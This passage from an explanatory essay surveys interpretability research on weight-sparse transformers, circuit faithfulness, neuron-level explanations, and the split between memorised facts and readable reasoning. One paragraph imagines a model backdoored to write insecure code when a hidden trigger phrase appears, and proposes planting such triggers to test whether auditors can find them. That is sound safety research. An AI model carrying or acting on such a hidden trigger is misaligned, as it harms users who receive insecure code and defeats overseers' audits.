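Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply matrices with few zeros. Making a model sparser at a fixed size also makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models readable, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

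They therefore also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with maps called bridges that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. So the ordinary model uses something that corresponds to this signal, but the experiment doesn't show that its whole circuit is the same as the sparse model's.

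It is less certain that the small circuits are faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a test that replaces activations with real ones from other inputs instead of averages. Drori (2026) reproduced their main results in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* and presented evidence that the circuits don't match what the models compute. A search for the smallest set of parts that can do a task may find a method that the full model doesn't rely on.

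Later work looked at single weights across all kinds of training text, not just one task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

Other researchers doubt that retraining is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse-autoencoder features. Cammarata (2026) goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field has overestimated superposition. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons, counting their positive and negative sides separately, have one main job, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained.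 Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job. They also cover only what a neuron responds to, which is just part of an explanation. For example, Google DeepMind could label a baseball neuron in Pythia but could not say how the weights make it respond to the right names.

### Opaque facts and readable reasoning

A complete explanation is at least a sensible goal for arithmetic, because there is a rule to find, but for facts it may amount to listing everything the model has stored. Lawrence Chan, who worked on the modular-addition study, gives canary strings as an extreme example. These are random strings that people place in documents so they can later tell whether a model was trained on those documents. Models can often recite them, even though the first half of a random string doesn't help predict the second.

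Chan suggests that this may do little harm. If no important reasoning depends heavily on opaque memorised content, researchers could leave the tables unexplained and study the circuits that use them. One of ARC's goals is a similar separation, between what a model has learned about the world and the machinery that computes with it.

Gao and colleagues built a simple version of this division into their sparse models. A separate table records how likely each of the 2,048 tokens is to follow any given token, so the sparse weights don't have to store these frequencies. The table has about 4.2 million entries, and each is easy to understand. But the approach doesn't extend far. A table based on the two preceding tokens would need 8.6 billion entries, and two tokens of context would still be too few for many names.

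Chan's suggestion works only if a model first looks facts up and then reasons with them in a form people can read. The Dallas example supports this, because replacing Texas with another state inside Haiku changed the capital it named, even though nobody had explained how the model gets from Dallas to Texas. But if an answer comes entirely through a direct link, like the one from Dallas to Austin, there is no intermediate reasoning to follow.

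Other findings suggest the boundary is often blurred. In Llama and Qwen, later words can start receiving information about a subject before the model has finished looking it up. In networks trained on partly wrong sums, many neurons seem both to add and to memorise. One reader of the athlete study suggested that models might also use mnemonics, storing a new fact by linking it to a coincidence among facts they already know. A table that works this way would contain some reasoning.

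Even a clean boundary would not be enough for every purpose. Suppose a model has memorised that it should write insecure code when it sees a particular phrase. Researchers could understand the circuit that writes the code and still not know which phrase triggers it, because the phrase is an entry in the table. Chan's suggestion is therefore most plausible for explaining behaviour that someone has already seen. To rule out behaviour that nobody has seen, researchers would also need to know what is in the table, though not necessarily how the weights store it. They could measure how serious this problem is by planting such phrases in a model and asking a separate team to find them.

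### Explaining the training instead of the weights

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording question whether we should look for understanding in a network's weights at all. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that understanding comes from the short description of the architecture, objective and learning rule. They conjecture that the same is true of brains, whose rules of development and learning may be much simpler than the connections they produce.

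Some of the best explanations of arithmetic are of this kind. The two-layer transformer that couldn't learn to multiply four-digit numbers succeeded when researchers added a second training task, so the failure came from the training, not the architecture. The account of how a few frequencies outgrow the others explains why networks learn to add with waves. But it doesn't predict which frequencies a particular network will use, since that depends on the random starting weights. To find out what to delete from one network to stop it adding, researchers still have to look inside it.

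For facts, the short description leaves out nearly everything of interest. A model outputs that the Colosseum is in Rome because its training text contained that fact, and the text is far longer than 100 lines. The code, the text and the random starting weights together determine the model, but the only general way to work out its answers from these is to train it again and run it.
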